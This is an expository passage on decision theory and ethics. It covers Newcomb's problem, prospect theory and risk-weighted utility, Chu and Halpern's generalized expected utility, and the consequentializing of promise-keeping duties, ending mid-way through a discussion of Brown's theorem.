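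The same gap affects arguments about how people ought to choose. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, drinking a glass of old malt whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given his actual beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He still satisfies the axioms if his preferences match those of some puritan who maximizes expected utility. To show that he has made a mistake, we need a further premise about how his preferences should relate to his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg would rather start from everyday notions of confidence and desire, refine them through empirical psychology, and defend norms of choice the way people defend moral norms, by weighing their pros and cons and testing them on cases.

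This seems right about what choices can establish, but it doesn't follow that the alternative representations all describe different minds. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares Zynda's numbers to an unusual scale for length. If we record a 2-meter rod as 10² and a 3-meter rod as 10³, we have to multiply the numbers instead of adding them to get the length of the two rods end to end, but the rods themselves are the same. Likewise, 8.2 and 2.8 can describe the same confidence as 0.8 and 0.2, as long as we also change the rule for combining them.

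On the draft's account, the state-dependent version isn't a change of scale, because a change of scale would replace each utility with a single new one. Keeping the promise and getting 6 had one utility, but now it has a utility of 12 in one state and 2 in the other. The Ann who gives her plan a 0.4 chance is therefore a different person from the Ann who gives it 0.8, even though they make the same choices. To tell them apart, we would need other evidence, such as what each has heard about the plan.

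### Newcomb's problem

Many philosophers think that probabilities that vary with the act are the right ones to use in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published in 1969, even though such probabilities looked like a trick when they made maximin fit. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Whichever she does, the prediction has a 99 percent chance of being correct.

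Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that the million is there, so with utilities equal to dollars,

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and the theory recommends taking one box. It would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

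Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. The box's contents are already fixed and the agent's choice can't change them, so the probability p that the million is there must be the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is. As with the two robots and the fire alarm, the theories use the same formula and utilities and differ only in the probabilities.

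Commenters on *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* write the evidential probability as P(O | a) and the causal one as P(O | do(a)), where do(a) means setting the act to a, which removes the causal influences on the act but keeps the act's effects. One commenter supposes that the agent's way of deciding causes both the prediction and her choice. If an outsider took control of her after the prediction and made her take both boxes, the prediction would not change, and she could collect $1,001,000.

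The commenter contrasts this with a predictor that can see the future, in which case the choice itself causes the prediction. Even the outsider couldn't surprise such a predictor, and causal decision theory would also recommend taking one box. So knowing that an agent uses causal probabilities isn't enough to determine what those probabilities are, because they depend on what she thinks causes what.

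Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so usually leave with far more money. A participant in the thread objected by comparing evidential decision theory to a stopped clock, which at the right moment is more accurate than a clock that runs five minutes fast. On this view, getting the better result in one contrived case doesn't show that the method works.

Wald's theorem also bears on the dispute. If the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes dominates taking one, so no fixed probability makes taking one box better. But we can define the states differently.

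| Act | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates the other in this table. Fixed probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give expected values of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, the same as in evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist will object that the columns aren't proper states, because a state is supposed to be something the agent doesn't control, and whether the prediction is correct is partly up to the agent. If the million is in the box, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it wrong.

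## Replacing multiplication and addition

Choosing probabilities to fit a procedure doesn't change the expected-value formula. Some rules combine likelihoods and values differently, for instance by giving an unlikely outcome more weight than its probability. We can adjust the utilities to account for that difference and keep the ordinary formula, or we can replace the formula's multiplication and addition with other operations.

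### Weights in place of probabilities

Prospect theory takes the first step away from the formula, because it multiplies the value of a prize by a decision weight instead of a probability. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the weight of a gain with probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at about 0.61 for the typical participant in their experiment. For p = 0.01, p^γ is 0.060 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.994. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.61, is 1.090, so w(0.01) = 0.060/1.090 = 0.055. A 1 percent chance gets the weight that expected value would give a chance of 5.5 percent. Near certainty the curve errs the other way, and w(0.99) is only 0.912. Moving from 0.99 to certainty therefore adds 0.088 to the weight, while moving from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.009, which is the pattern behind Allais's choices.

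In the original version of the theory, from 1979, a gamble is worth the sum of w(p) × v(x) over its prizes, where v(x) is the value of gaining x. To get this from the ordinary formula, let the outcome be "prize x with chance p" and set

u(x, p) = w(p) × v(x) / p

Then p × u(x, p) = w(p) × v(x), and the expected utility of every gamble equals its value in prospect theory. The version of Ann who treats 0.8 as 0.5 is a special case. Her benefit of 10 gets a utility of 0.5 × 10/0.8 = 6.25, the same figure that the repair in the forum comment required.

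With Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the rewriting gives $100 won at a 1 in 100 chance 5.5 times the utility of $100 for certain. Some people who buy a lottery ticket may enjoy an unlikely win that much more. Others could buy one because they give a small chance extra weight when deciding, and then enjoy the money no more than any other $100. The rewriting assigns the same utilities to both kinds of buyer.

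Weighting each prize's probability separately can also rank a gamble above a sure amount that none of its prizes exceeds. Take a gamble with 100 equally likely prizes of $9.01, $9.02, and so on up to $10. Each prize has a weight of 0.055, so the weights add up to about 5.5. If each dollar has a value of 1, the gamble is worth about 52, while a certain $10 is worth 10. The rewritten calculation gives the same ranking. Tversky and Kahneman prefer to change the weights, though they note that one can also avoid such results by assuming that people discard obviously inferior gambles before weighing.

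### Weights that depend on rank

The economist John Quiggin's solution, which the 1992 version of prospect theory adopts, was to transform the chance of getting at least a certain amount instead of the chance of getting exactly that amount. For gains, the weight of prize x is

w(chance of x or more) − w(chance of more than x)

These weights add up to 1, so the gamble with 100 prizes is now worth between 9.01 and 10. But a prize's weight now depends on the rest of the gamble. The following examples show the weight given to a 10 percent chance of $100 in three different gambles.

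| The other prizes | How to find the weight of $100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (0.90) | w(0.10) | 0.186 |
| $200 (0.45), nothing (0.45) | w(0.55) − w(0.45) | 0.051 |
| $200 (0.90) | 1 − w(0.90) | 0.288 |

The label "$100 with chance 0.10" would need three different utilities, 1.86, 0.51 and 2.88 times the value of a certain $100, so it must also include the $100's rank among the prizes. Adding the chance of getting something better would be enough, but changing any other prize can alter that chance, so the safe label refers to the whole gamble, as in "$100 from this gamble".

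Independence then places no constraint on choices. The axiom is about mixing gambles, but a mixture is a different gamble, so nobody can win "$100 from this gamble" in it. Since the mixed gambles contain none of the original outcomes, no choice between them can conflict with the choice between the originals. Any agent therefore satisfies the axiom over the labeled outcomes, even one who violates it over sums of money.

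The weights can also apply when nobody has stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between prospects that depended on how far the Dow Jones index would rise by the next day's close.

| Prospect | Rise below 30 points | Rise of 30 to 35 | Rise above 35 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| g | $25,000 | nothing | $75,000 | 32% |
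| f′ | nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| g′ | nothing | nothing | $75,000 | 77% |

The managers chose between f and g, then between f′ and g′. Within each pair, both prospects pay the same amount if the rise is below 30, and the two pairs differ only in that amount. Yet 53 percent of the managers picked f and g′. Of 98 Stanford students who faced similar bets on a football game, 46 percent made the corresponding choices.

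To explain this, the theory gives each event a weight W that need not be additive. The managers' choices imply that removing the middle band (30 to 35) lowers the weight more when it makes a certain event uncertain than when it reduces "30 or above" to "above 35". With an additive probability, the two losses would be equal. The theory has no probability p to divide by, so the rewriting must introduce one. Any nonzero probabilities will work, because the utilities can be adjusted to compensate, as they were when they varied with the state.

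### Pettigrew's recasting of risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule of this kind as rational, where Tversky and Kahneman offer theirs only as a description. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst utility an act can yield and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p², an agent gives less weight to improvements she might not get. Suppose a gamble yields utilities of 1, 2 and 4 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The chance of at least 2 is 0.7 and the chance of 4 is 0.4, so the gamble is worth

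1 + 0.7² × (2 − 1) + 0.4² × (4 − 2) = 1.81

compared with an ordinary expected utility of 2.5.

Richard Pettigrew's blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) shows how to rewrite Buchak's formula as an expected value. Each outcome's weight in the formula equals its probability p times a factor s, which depends on r and on the outcome's rank. The middle outcome, for example, has a weight of 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33, which is 0.3 × 1.1. Each term of the sum is therefore p × s × u. We can group this as (p × s) × u, so that the agent gives ordinary utilities unusual weights, or as p × (s × u), so that she weights utilities by probability as usual but the utilities belong to pairs of an outcome and an act.

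| Outcome | Probability | Utility for certain | Factor | Utility from this gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| middle | 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| highest | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The ordinary expectation of the last column is 0.51 + 0.66 + 0.64 = 1.81, as before. Moving a bracket can't change the agent's preferences, so we can't infer from them where it belongs.

Buchak had already objected to rewritings of this type. Each outcome-act pair can result from only one act, so the utilities in one act's calculation put no limits on those in another's. For almost any probabilities, we can use any utilities with the right average, so we can't predict an agent's next choice from her past ones. Pettigrew avoids this problem by fixing how the pairs' utilities are related. Once we know the agent's probabilities, her risk function and her utilities for outcomes that are certain,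 the factors determine the utility of every pair. If her preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, the probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities of outcomes that are certain, apart from their zero and unit. Unlike the indicator, this representation can be used to predict her choices about gambles she hasn't yet faced.

Buchak's other objection is that an outcome-act pair mixes means and ends. She takes decision theory to describe how an agent pursues ends by suitable means, so she thinks utilities should attach to the ends alone. In reply, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* borrows a case from Bernard Williams in which a person will be shot whether or not I am the one who shoots. It seems reasonable to regard the death as worse if I cause it. We could work out how bad that is by starting with how bad the same death would be at someone else's hands and adjusting for my part in it. Pettigrew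 treats risk in the same way. He starts with the utility of an outcome received for certain, which comes as close as possible to the value of the outcome by itself, and adjusts it for the riskiness of the act.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the adjusted utilities don't behave like things a person could care about. Read literally, the last column of the table means that the agent likes the lowest outcome of the gamble better than the highest, 1.7 to 1.6. But this ranking depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary in the theory. If we subtract 4 from each certain utility, they become −3, −2 and 0, and the same factors turn these into −5.1, −2.2 and 0. The gamble is then worth −2.19 instead of 1.81, and all the agent's preferences stay the same. Yet the highest outcome is now the best, and the lowest outcome, which was better from the gamble than for certain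 (1.7 to 1), is now worse (−5.1 to −3). Pettigrew explains the factor of 1.7 by saying that an agent who ends up with the lowest outcome at least had a chance of more. That can't be why she values it more highly if a change of scale that leaves her preferences the same makes her value it less.

So the recasting gives a disciplined account of which acts the agent prefers but a poor account of what she likes about their results. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) holds that the preferences between acts are what matter, and he concludes that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that it cannot. The arithmetic supports Pettigrew's conclusion if utilities may attach to outcome-act pairs, but it isn't enough if utilities have to measure the agent's ends.

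### Other operations

Chu and Halpern's approach is the reverse of Pettigrew's: they keep the agent's utilities and change the formula. In their generalized expected utility, a plausibility measure Pl takes the place of probability. It gives every event a value, which may be a number or a word such as "unlikely", and some values may be incomparable. The impossible event gets the lowest value and the certain event gets the highest. If one event includes another, it is at least as plausible. Utilities can also be anything that the agent can compare, and the comparisons needn't even be transitive. An operation ⊗ replaces multiplication and an operation ⊕ replaces addition, so that

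GEU(a) = ⊕ₓ Pl(a yields utility x) ⊗ x

where x runs over the utilities that act a can yield.

The operations must satisfy only a few constraints. The order in which ⊕ combines terms must not affect the total, and a utility that the agent is certain to get must keep its value. Comparisons between totals must agree with comparisons between utilities. Improving one term need not improve the total.

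Maximin needs only two plausibility values, 0 for the impossible event and 1 for every other event. Let 1 ⊗ x = x and 0 ⊗ x = ∞, and let ⊕ pick the smaller number. For Ann, breaking her promise is then worth min(10, 0) = 0, and keeping it is worth 6. When we matched maximin by choosing probabilities, the agent had to be certain of a different state for each act. Here she has one set of beliefs, under which every state is possible, and this much better describes someone who has no idea of the odds.

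Minimax regret, which picks the act whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest, is harder to represent because its ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available. Suppose there are two states, and acts a, b and c have utilities of (8, 0), (2, 4) and (0, 11). If only a and b are available, the best results in the two states are 8 and 4. Act a falls short by at most 4 and b by at most 6, so the rule picks a. Adding c raises the best result in the second state to 11. The largest shortfalls are then 11 for a, 7 for b and 8 for c, so the rule picks b.

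No probabilities would make b the best of the three in an ordinary calculation, since tossing a coin between a and c gives expected utilities of 4 and 5.5 in the two states, more than b gives in either. Chu and Halpern represent the rule as follows. For any event X, let M(X) be the highest utility that any available act yields in any state in X, and let M be the highest utility overall. Set

Pl(X) = e^(M(X) − M), p ⊗ x = x − ln p

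with p ⊗ x = ∞ if p is 0, and again let ⊕ pick the smaller number. Generalized expected utility then equals M minus the act's largest regret.

| | Only a and b available | All three available |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of state 1 | 1 | e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 |
| Plausibility of state 2 | e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02 | 1 |
| Value of a | min(8, 0 + 4) = 4 | min(8 + 3, 0) = 0 |
| Value of b | min(2, 4 + 4) = 2 | min(2 + 3, 4) = 4 |
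| Value of c | – | min(0 + 3, 11) = 3 |

The values give the right order in both menus. But when c becomes available, the first state's plausibility falls from 1 to 0.05 and the second's rises from 0.02 to 1, although the agent has learned nothing about which state is actual. The plausibilities reflect how much is at stake in each state. They satisfy Chu and Halpern's definition, and they can't contradict any beliefs used by minimax regret, because it uses none. But reading them as the agent's beliefs would be badly misleading.

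### What the three theorems establish

The most general theorem is that every preference relation on acts can be represented as generalized expected utility, provided that acts are functions from states to consequences and each act has only finitely many consequences. The relation may be incomplete or cyclic.

Chu and Halpern prove this with a short construction. Each consequence serves as its own utility and each event as its own plausibility. "Multiplying" an event by a consequence pairs every state in the event with that consequence, and "adding" collects the pairs into one set. The expected utility of Ann's breaking the promise is the set {(plan works, 10), (plan fails, 0)}, which is just the act itself described state by state. Every act is its own expected utility in this way. Chu and Halpern then stipulate that one total is at least as good as another whenever the agent likes the first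 act at least as much as the second. The agent's verdicts are therefore built into the comparison of totals, rather than into the utilities as they are with the indicator.

Even this theorem cannot represent every preference. Suppose Alice prefers her red umbrella to her blue one, but the only consequences on the list are getting wet and staying dry. Both umbrellas then correspond to the same function, so they get the same total whatever operations we choose, and the total cannot reflect her preference. Including the umbrella's color in the consequences would fix this, but that is redescription again.

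The second theorem is about decision rules, whose representations must leave the agent's tastes and beliefs unchanged. A rule has a generalized expected-utility representation if and only if it is uniform and respects utility.

Some acts yield the same utility in every state, and a rule respects utility if it ranks those acts from highest utility to lowest. A rule that always ranks lower utilities higher fails this condition. By the first theorem, each ranking it produces can be represented with suitable new utilities. The rule itself has no representation, because a representation that keeps the meaning of the original utilities must rank a guaranteed 6 above a guaranteed 3, and this rule ranks the 3 higher.

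A rule is uniform if it never distinguishes between acts that have the same description in terms of tastes and beliefs. For rules that use no beliefs, two acts have the same description if they yield the same utility in each state. For rules that use beliefs, two acts have the same description if, for each utility, both acts are equally likely to yield it.

The word "exactly" excludes a well-known rule named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. In Chu and Halpern's counterexample there are three states. Act a yields utilities of 1, 2 and 3 in them, and act b yields 3, 2 and 1. The agent's degree of belief in an event is 1 if the event includes both of the first two states, and 0 otherwise. In other words, she is sure that one of the first two states is actual but has no opinion about which. Choquet's rule starts with the lowest utility and adds each step upward, multiplied by the degree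 of belief that the act yields at least that much:

value of a = 1 + 0 × (2 − 1) + 0 × (3 − 2) = 1

value of b = 1 + 1 × (2 − 1) + 0 × (3 − 2) = 2

The second step counts for b because b yields at least 2 in both of the first two states. But each utility comes from a single state, and her degree of belief in any single state is 0. The utilities 1, 2 and 3 therefore each have a likelihood of 0 under both acts, so generalized expected utility must assign both acts the same value.

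A cautious gambler would side with Choquet's rule over the framework in this case, because as far as she can tell, b guarantees her 2 and a guarantees her only 1.

Chu and Halpern concede that uniformity is not compelling here. We can still get the same ranking if we describe the agent's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that give the first two states a total probability of 1. The lowest expected utility over that set is 1 for a and 2 for b. But a set of probability functions is a different account of her beliefs, so this doesn't count as representing Choquet's rule.

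The difficulty disappears with ordinary probabilities, because the chance of getting at least 2 is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 2 and exactly 3. Rank-dependent utility and the 1992 version of prospect theory are therefore uniform when the probabilities are given, and both have representations.

The third theorem uses a looser kind of translation, called an ordinal representation, which may change the utilities and plausibilities as long as their order stays the same. A rule has an ordinal representation if and only if it weakly respects utility. This means that it ranks constant acts, those with the same consequence in every state, in the order of their utilities. Choquet's rule meets this condition, so it has an ordinal representation.

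The proof attaches labels to the values. It pairs each consequence's utility with the consequence itself, and each event's plausibility with the event. Comparisons between utilities or between plausibilities ignore the labels, so the order stays the same, but the totals include the labels and therefore describe each act completely. This is redescription again, applied to the utilities and plausibilities. The condition is also easy to satisfy when outcomes are defined broadly. If every outcome includes the state in which it occurs, and there is more than one state, no act is constant, so a rule can't rank constant acts wrongly.

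### How much of expected value is left

The generalized formula keeps the layout of an expected-value calculation, in which likelihoods are combined with utilities and the results are combined into a total. Which other properties it keeps depends on the operations. In ordinary addition, raising one term raises the total by the same amount, so a gain in one state can make up for a loss in another. With the minimum as ⊕, terms of 4 and 1 give the same total as terms of 9 and 1, namely 1. The formula then correctly represents an agent who uses maximin, because neither her rule nor the minimum trades one state off against another.

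Generalized representations also aren't unique. In Savage's theory, someone whose preferences satisfy all his postulates has only one assignment of probabilities, but Chu and Halpern point out that she has many generalized representations, including the one in which each act is its own expected utility. They anticipate the objection that a formula that fits every preference can't guide a choice, and reply that they want a framework for comparing rules, not another rule. Each of Savage's postulates corresponds to a constraint on the framework, so we can add the constraints one at a time and see which preferences each excludes. Some natural-looking constraints exclude none. For example, every preference relation still has a representation even if we require that improving a term never make the total worse.

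A shared layout can also help with computing. Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex (2007), in *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities*, adapt Chu and Halpern's structures so that the same algorithms can handle many kinds of decision problem, with sums in some places and minima or maxima in others. The algorithms save work by using laws that the operations obey. For example, to add up many products that share a factor, a program can add the other factors first and multiply once at the end. This works because multiplication distributes over addition, a law that Chu and Halpern don't require of ⊗ and ⊕.

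For the same reason, the representation of maximin is more useful than the one that covers every preference relation. A program can apply the maximin representation if it has the utilities and an instruction to take the smallest. With the general representation, it can easily assemble each total, but must then look up which total the agent prefers. Chu and Halpern acknowledge that their representations are only as compact as the descriptions of the operations and of the order on totals. If an agent's preferences follow no pattern, the shortest description of that order may be a complete list of her preferences.

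## Writing the act into its outcome: how duties become values

The rule "Never break a promise" contains no numbers. To turn it into a rule about maximizing value, one has to decide how bad a broken promise is, and for whom. Philosophers have a method for doing this, and most of the debate about how widely it applies concerns agents who know exactly what each act would lead to. Uncertainty brings further problems, so suppose for now that Ann knows her plan will work. Outcomes here are always understood broadly, so that they include the act itself.

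### The recipe

The recipe goes back to Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the central passage, where Dreier counts the morally relevant features of an act, according to a given theory, as features of its consequences. If the theory includes a rule against breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The recipe leaves open how bad it is. For an absolute prohibition, Dreier gives promise-breaking a "lexically prior negative weight", so other features matter only when two outcomes tie on broken promises.

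A fixed penalty of 5 works if a large enough benefit can outweigh Ann's duty to keep her promise. It is too small if her duty is absolute, because keeping the promise for a benefit of 3 must then rank above breaking it for 1,000. The recipe requires knowing only which features matter to the theory and how much, while the rank and indicator constructions require knowing the theory's verdicts in advance.

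Douglas Portmore's version, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), takes whatever considerations a theory uses to decide whether acts are right or wrong and uses them to rank outcomes instead. He argues that this works for any plausible theory. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, describes Portmore as claiming that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world, including verdicts about which acts go beyond duty.

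### Abe's promise

Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common-sense morality holds that he may not break his promise, other things being equal. Under the recipe applied to Ann, however, he must break it. With a penalty of 5 for each broken promise, breaking his own scores −5, and keeping it scores −10 because Bert and Carl break theirs.

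A larger penalty for broken promises only strengthens the case for Abe to break his. If each broken promise lowers an outcome's value by k, the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise is better by k, because it contains one broken promise instead of two. Giving promises absolute priority doesn't help either, since one broken promise is then better than two whatever else is at stake. Nozick, whom Brown quotes, calls a theory that simply minimizes violations of rights a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone who thinks that rights are side constraints, or limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, thinks that Abe must respect them even if more violations result.

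One could say that a promise broken in order to prevent other breaches is worse than two ordinary breaches. A single ranking would then give the right verdict about Abe. But everyone would have to accept that ranking, including a bystander with no promises at stake, who should then hope that Bert and Carl break their word. Most consequentializers think that two broken promises are plainly worse than one. (The Stanford entry mentions Dougherty and Setiya as exceptions who do without rankings that vary from person to person.)

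### A ranking for each agent, and for each day

The usual repair is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. Suppose Abe's ranking assigns −15 to his own broken promise and −5 to anyone else's. Breaking his promise then scores −15, while keeping it scores −10 because two other people break theirs, so he keeps it. A bystander's ranking assigns −5 to each of the three broken promises, so the outcome in which Abe breaks his is better, at −5 rather than −10. Value that depends on the agent in this way is called agent-relative. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* draws a matching distinction between moral theories, calling a theory agent-neutral if it gives people only common aims.

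The extra weight of 15 is enough when Abe could prevent two breaches, but not when he could prevent four, which have a total disvalue of 20. If he must not break his promise however many breaches that would prevent, no finite weight is enough. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* similarly represents an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

Portmore tries to give the ranking independent support, so that it isn't just another number chosen to produce the right answer. As Sachs describes Portmore's account, one outcome is better relative to Abe than another if Abe has better reasons to prefer it. Sachs gives the example of a person who could kill someone to prevent five killings by others. That person might have better reason to prefer not killing, because killing would destroy his sense of integrity. The Stanford entry offers a more general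 reason, which is that people bear a special responsibility for their own acts, so Abe should blame himself more for breaking his promise than for letting two others break theirs.

Mark Schroeder objects that "better relative to Abe" is a theorist's notion, so nobody can find claims about it compelling before learning the theory. But people already have opinions about what a given person ought to prefer. Dreier points out, for example, that it is fitting for each of two parents to prefer the safety of their own children to the safety of the other's. These opinions can conflict with a moral theory's verdicts. Suppose a theory holds that a father should turn his daughter in to the police, but we think he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. Portmore would have us revise whichever judgment fits worse with our other beliefs. The ranking then depends partly on what we think people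 ought to prefer, so the finished theory may no longer match every verdict of the original.

Agent-relative value isn't enough if the broken promises all belong to one person. Suppose Ann will break two promises tomorrow unless she breaks one today. If each of her own broken promises counts as −15, keeping today's promise scores −30 and breaking it scores −15. A theory that forbids breaking a promise even to reduce one's own total of broken promises needs value that also depends on the time. Today, Ann's ranking would assign −15 to a breach today and −5 to each breach tomorrow, so keeping today's promise would score −10 and breaking it would score −15. Tomorrow, the higher weight would apply to the promises due then.

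These numbers produce the required verdict, but the reason for them is weaker than in Abe's case. Ann is responsible for tomorrow's promises too, so special responsibility for her own acts doesn't explain why she should care less about tomorrow's promises than today's. The Stanford entry treats it as an open question whether consequentializers can explain such verdicts plausibly.

### Acts that are permissible but not required

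Common-sense morality also leaves some choices to the agent. In the Stanford entry's example, you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. You may take the aspirin, which would relieve more pain, or give it to the stranger. You could still give it away if it were slightly more effective, so, as with Ann's promises to her brother and sister, the permission doesn't mean the two outcomes are tied.

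Consequentializers usually use two rankings of outcomes. On Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism, an act is permissible unless some alternative has an outcome that is better both overall and for everyone except the agent. Suppose you have one aspirin, and relieving your severe headache is worth 5 while relieving someone else's mild one is worth 1. Taking the aspirin is better overall, by 5 to 1, but giving it away is better for others, by 1 to 0. Neither act ranks higher on both, so you may do either.

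This theory lets people sacrifice their interests but doesn't let them favor themselves. Suppose you and two strangers are in equal, moderate pain. You have two painkillers and need both because you have built up a tolerance, while each stranger needs only one. If relief is worth 3 per person, giving the tablets away is better overall, by 6 to 3, and better for others, by 6 to 0, so you would have to give them away. To permit keeping them, Portmore's Schefflerian utilitarianism replaces the overall ranking with one that counts the agent's well-being ten times. Keeping the tablets then scores higher in that ranking, by 30 to 6, and giving them away still scores higher in the ranking for others, by 6 to 0, so both acts are permissible. If the tablets could relieve eleven strangers, giving them away would score higher in both rankings, with 33 against 30 in the first, and would again be required.

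The Stanford entry concedes that the multiplier of ten is arbitrary and that the second ranking looks ad hoc. The theory also poses a problem for anyone who wants an expected-value calculation, because it gives each outcome two values and never combines them into a single number to maximize.

### Brown's theorem

Brown tried to show that the recipe fails for some theories even under a generous definition of consequentialism. He requires only that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart agree about which acts are right, not why. He also lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximize, much as eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for whatever substance burning things release. There turned out to be no such substance, and a moral theory may likewise imply that there is nothing that all and only right acts maximize.

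In Brown's model, an outcome is a possible world, and an agent chooses from a finite menu of worlds. A theory's rightness function, Rᵢ(A), gives the worlds in menu A that agent i may choose. A theory of the good is a complete and transitive ranking of all possible worlds. The rightness function maximizes a ranking if, for every agent i and every menu A, Rᵢ(A) consists of the highest-ranked worlds in A. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if its rightness function maximizes exactly one such ranking, and he proves that this is equivalent to meeting all of the following conditions.

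| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any agents i and j and any menu A |
| No moral dilemmas | Rᵢ(A) is never empty |
| Dominance | If x is right and y is wrong in menu A, then y is wrong in every menu that contains both |

A consequentialist theory meets these conditions. A shared ranking gives everyone the same verdicts, and a finite menu always has at least one world at the top. If x is at the top of a menu and y isn't, x ranks above y, so y can't be at the top of any menu that includes x.

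To prove the converse, Brown picks any agent and derives a ranking from the theory's verdicts about pairs of worlds. World y ranks at least as high as world x if the agent may choose y when x is the only alternative. Since there are no dilemmas, the agent may choose at least one world from every pair, so the ranking is complete.

To show that the ranking is also transitive, suppose that z ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as x, but z does not rank at least as high as x. Then only x is right in the choice between x and z, so dominance makes z wrong in the menu of all three. If y were right in that menu, dominance would make z wrong in the choice between y and z, but we assumed z is right there. So y is also wrong in the menu of three. By the same reasoning, x is wrong in that menu, since otherwise dominance would make y wrong in the choice between x and y. No option in the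 menu is then right, which contradicts the ban on dilemmas.

The ranking also gives the correct verdict for larger menus. If x is right in A, it must rank at least as high as every other world y in A, because otherwise only y would be right in the choice between the two, and dominance would make x wrong in A. If x is wrong in A, some y is right there, so dominance makes x wrong when y is the only alternative, and x ranks below y. Agent neutrality extends this result to every other agent. No other ranking would work, because the verdicts about pairs determine how any two worlds rank.

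### Theories that break the conditions

Side constraints can't be captured by an agent-neutral ranking, meaning one that is the same for every agent. Suppose that only Abe breaks a promise in one world, and only Bert does in another. If Abe is choosing between them, he must choose the world in which Bert breaks his promise, but if Bert is choosing, he must choose the other. A shared ranking would have to put each world above the other, which is impossible. Unlike the case with Carl, this argument doesn't assume that two broken promises are worse than one.

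A theory with several absolute prohibitions can break the condition against dilemmas. If violating a right is always wrong, and people sometimes can't avoid violating some right, then in those situations everything they could do is wrong.

Brown's main example of a theory that breaks dominance is a version of satisficing. It permits an act if total well-being in its outcome is at least 0.8 times the total in every alternative.

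| | First menu | Second menu |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100, right | 100, right |
| World 2 | 80, wrong | 80, right |
| World 3 | 120, right | not available |
| World 4 | not available | 60, wrong |
| Lowest permissible total | 0.8 × 120 = 96 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |

World 1 is right and World 2 wrong in the first menu. World 1 is still available in the second menu, so Dominance requires World 2 to be wrong there too, but the theory permits it. A utility function would have to make u(1) higher than u(2) for the first menu and equal to it for the second. Brown defines "the good" as what people ought to maximize. A satisficer of this kind thinks well-being is good, but the theory doesn't require people to maximize well-being or anything else, so it has no "good" in Brown's sense.

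Self/other utilitarianism breaks dominance without any threshold. Suppose the agent and one other person would have well-being levels of (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0) in three worlds, with the agent's level first. The agent may choose (1, 1), which is best overall, or (0, 1), which is equally good for the other person. He may not choose (1, 0), which is worse than (1, 1) by both standards. If (1, 1) becomes unavailable, the remaining worlds are equally good overall, and he may choose either. So (1, 0) is wrong alongside (0, 1) in the larger menu but right alongside it in the smaller one. (Brown's wording of the theory permits any act that comes first or ties for first in either ranking. That differs slightly from the Stanford entry's version but gives the same verdicts here.)

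A third theory, which Brown calls Paretian utilitarianism, is for someone who thinks comparing one person's well-being with another's is meaningless. On this theory, an act is wrong only if some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When the options are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), choosing (1, 0) is wrong because (2, 0) is better for one person and worse for neither. Without (2, 0), choosing either (0, 1) or (1, 0) is right, so dominance fails again.

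### Exactly one ranking

Brown considers whether agent-relative value could rescue the claim that side constraints are a form of consequentialism. Two runners in a race share a goal in one sense, since each wants to win, but a different outcome counts as winning for each. Likewise, everyone might aim at respecting rights, each by respecting them himself. To model this, Brown ranks pairs of a world and a person. A person such as Abe then compares only the pairs that contain him.

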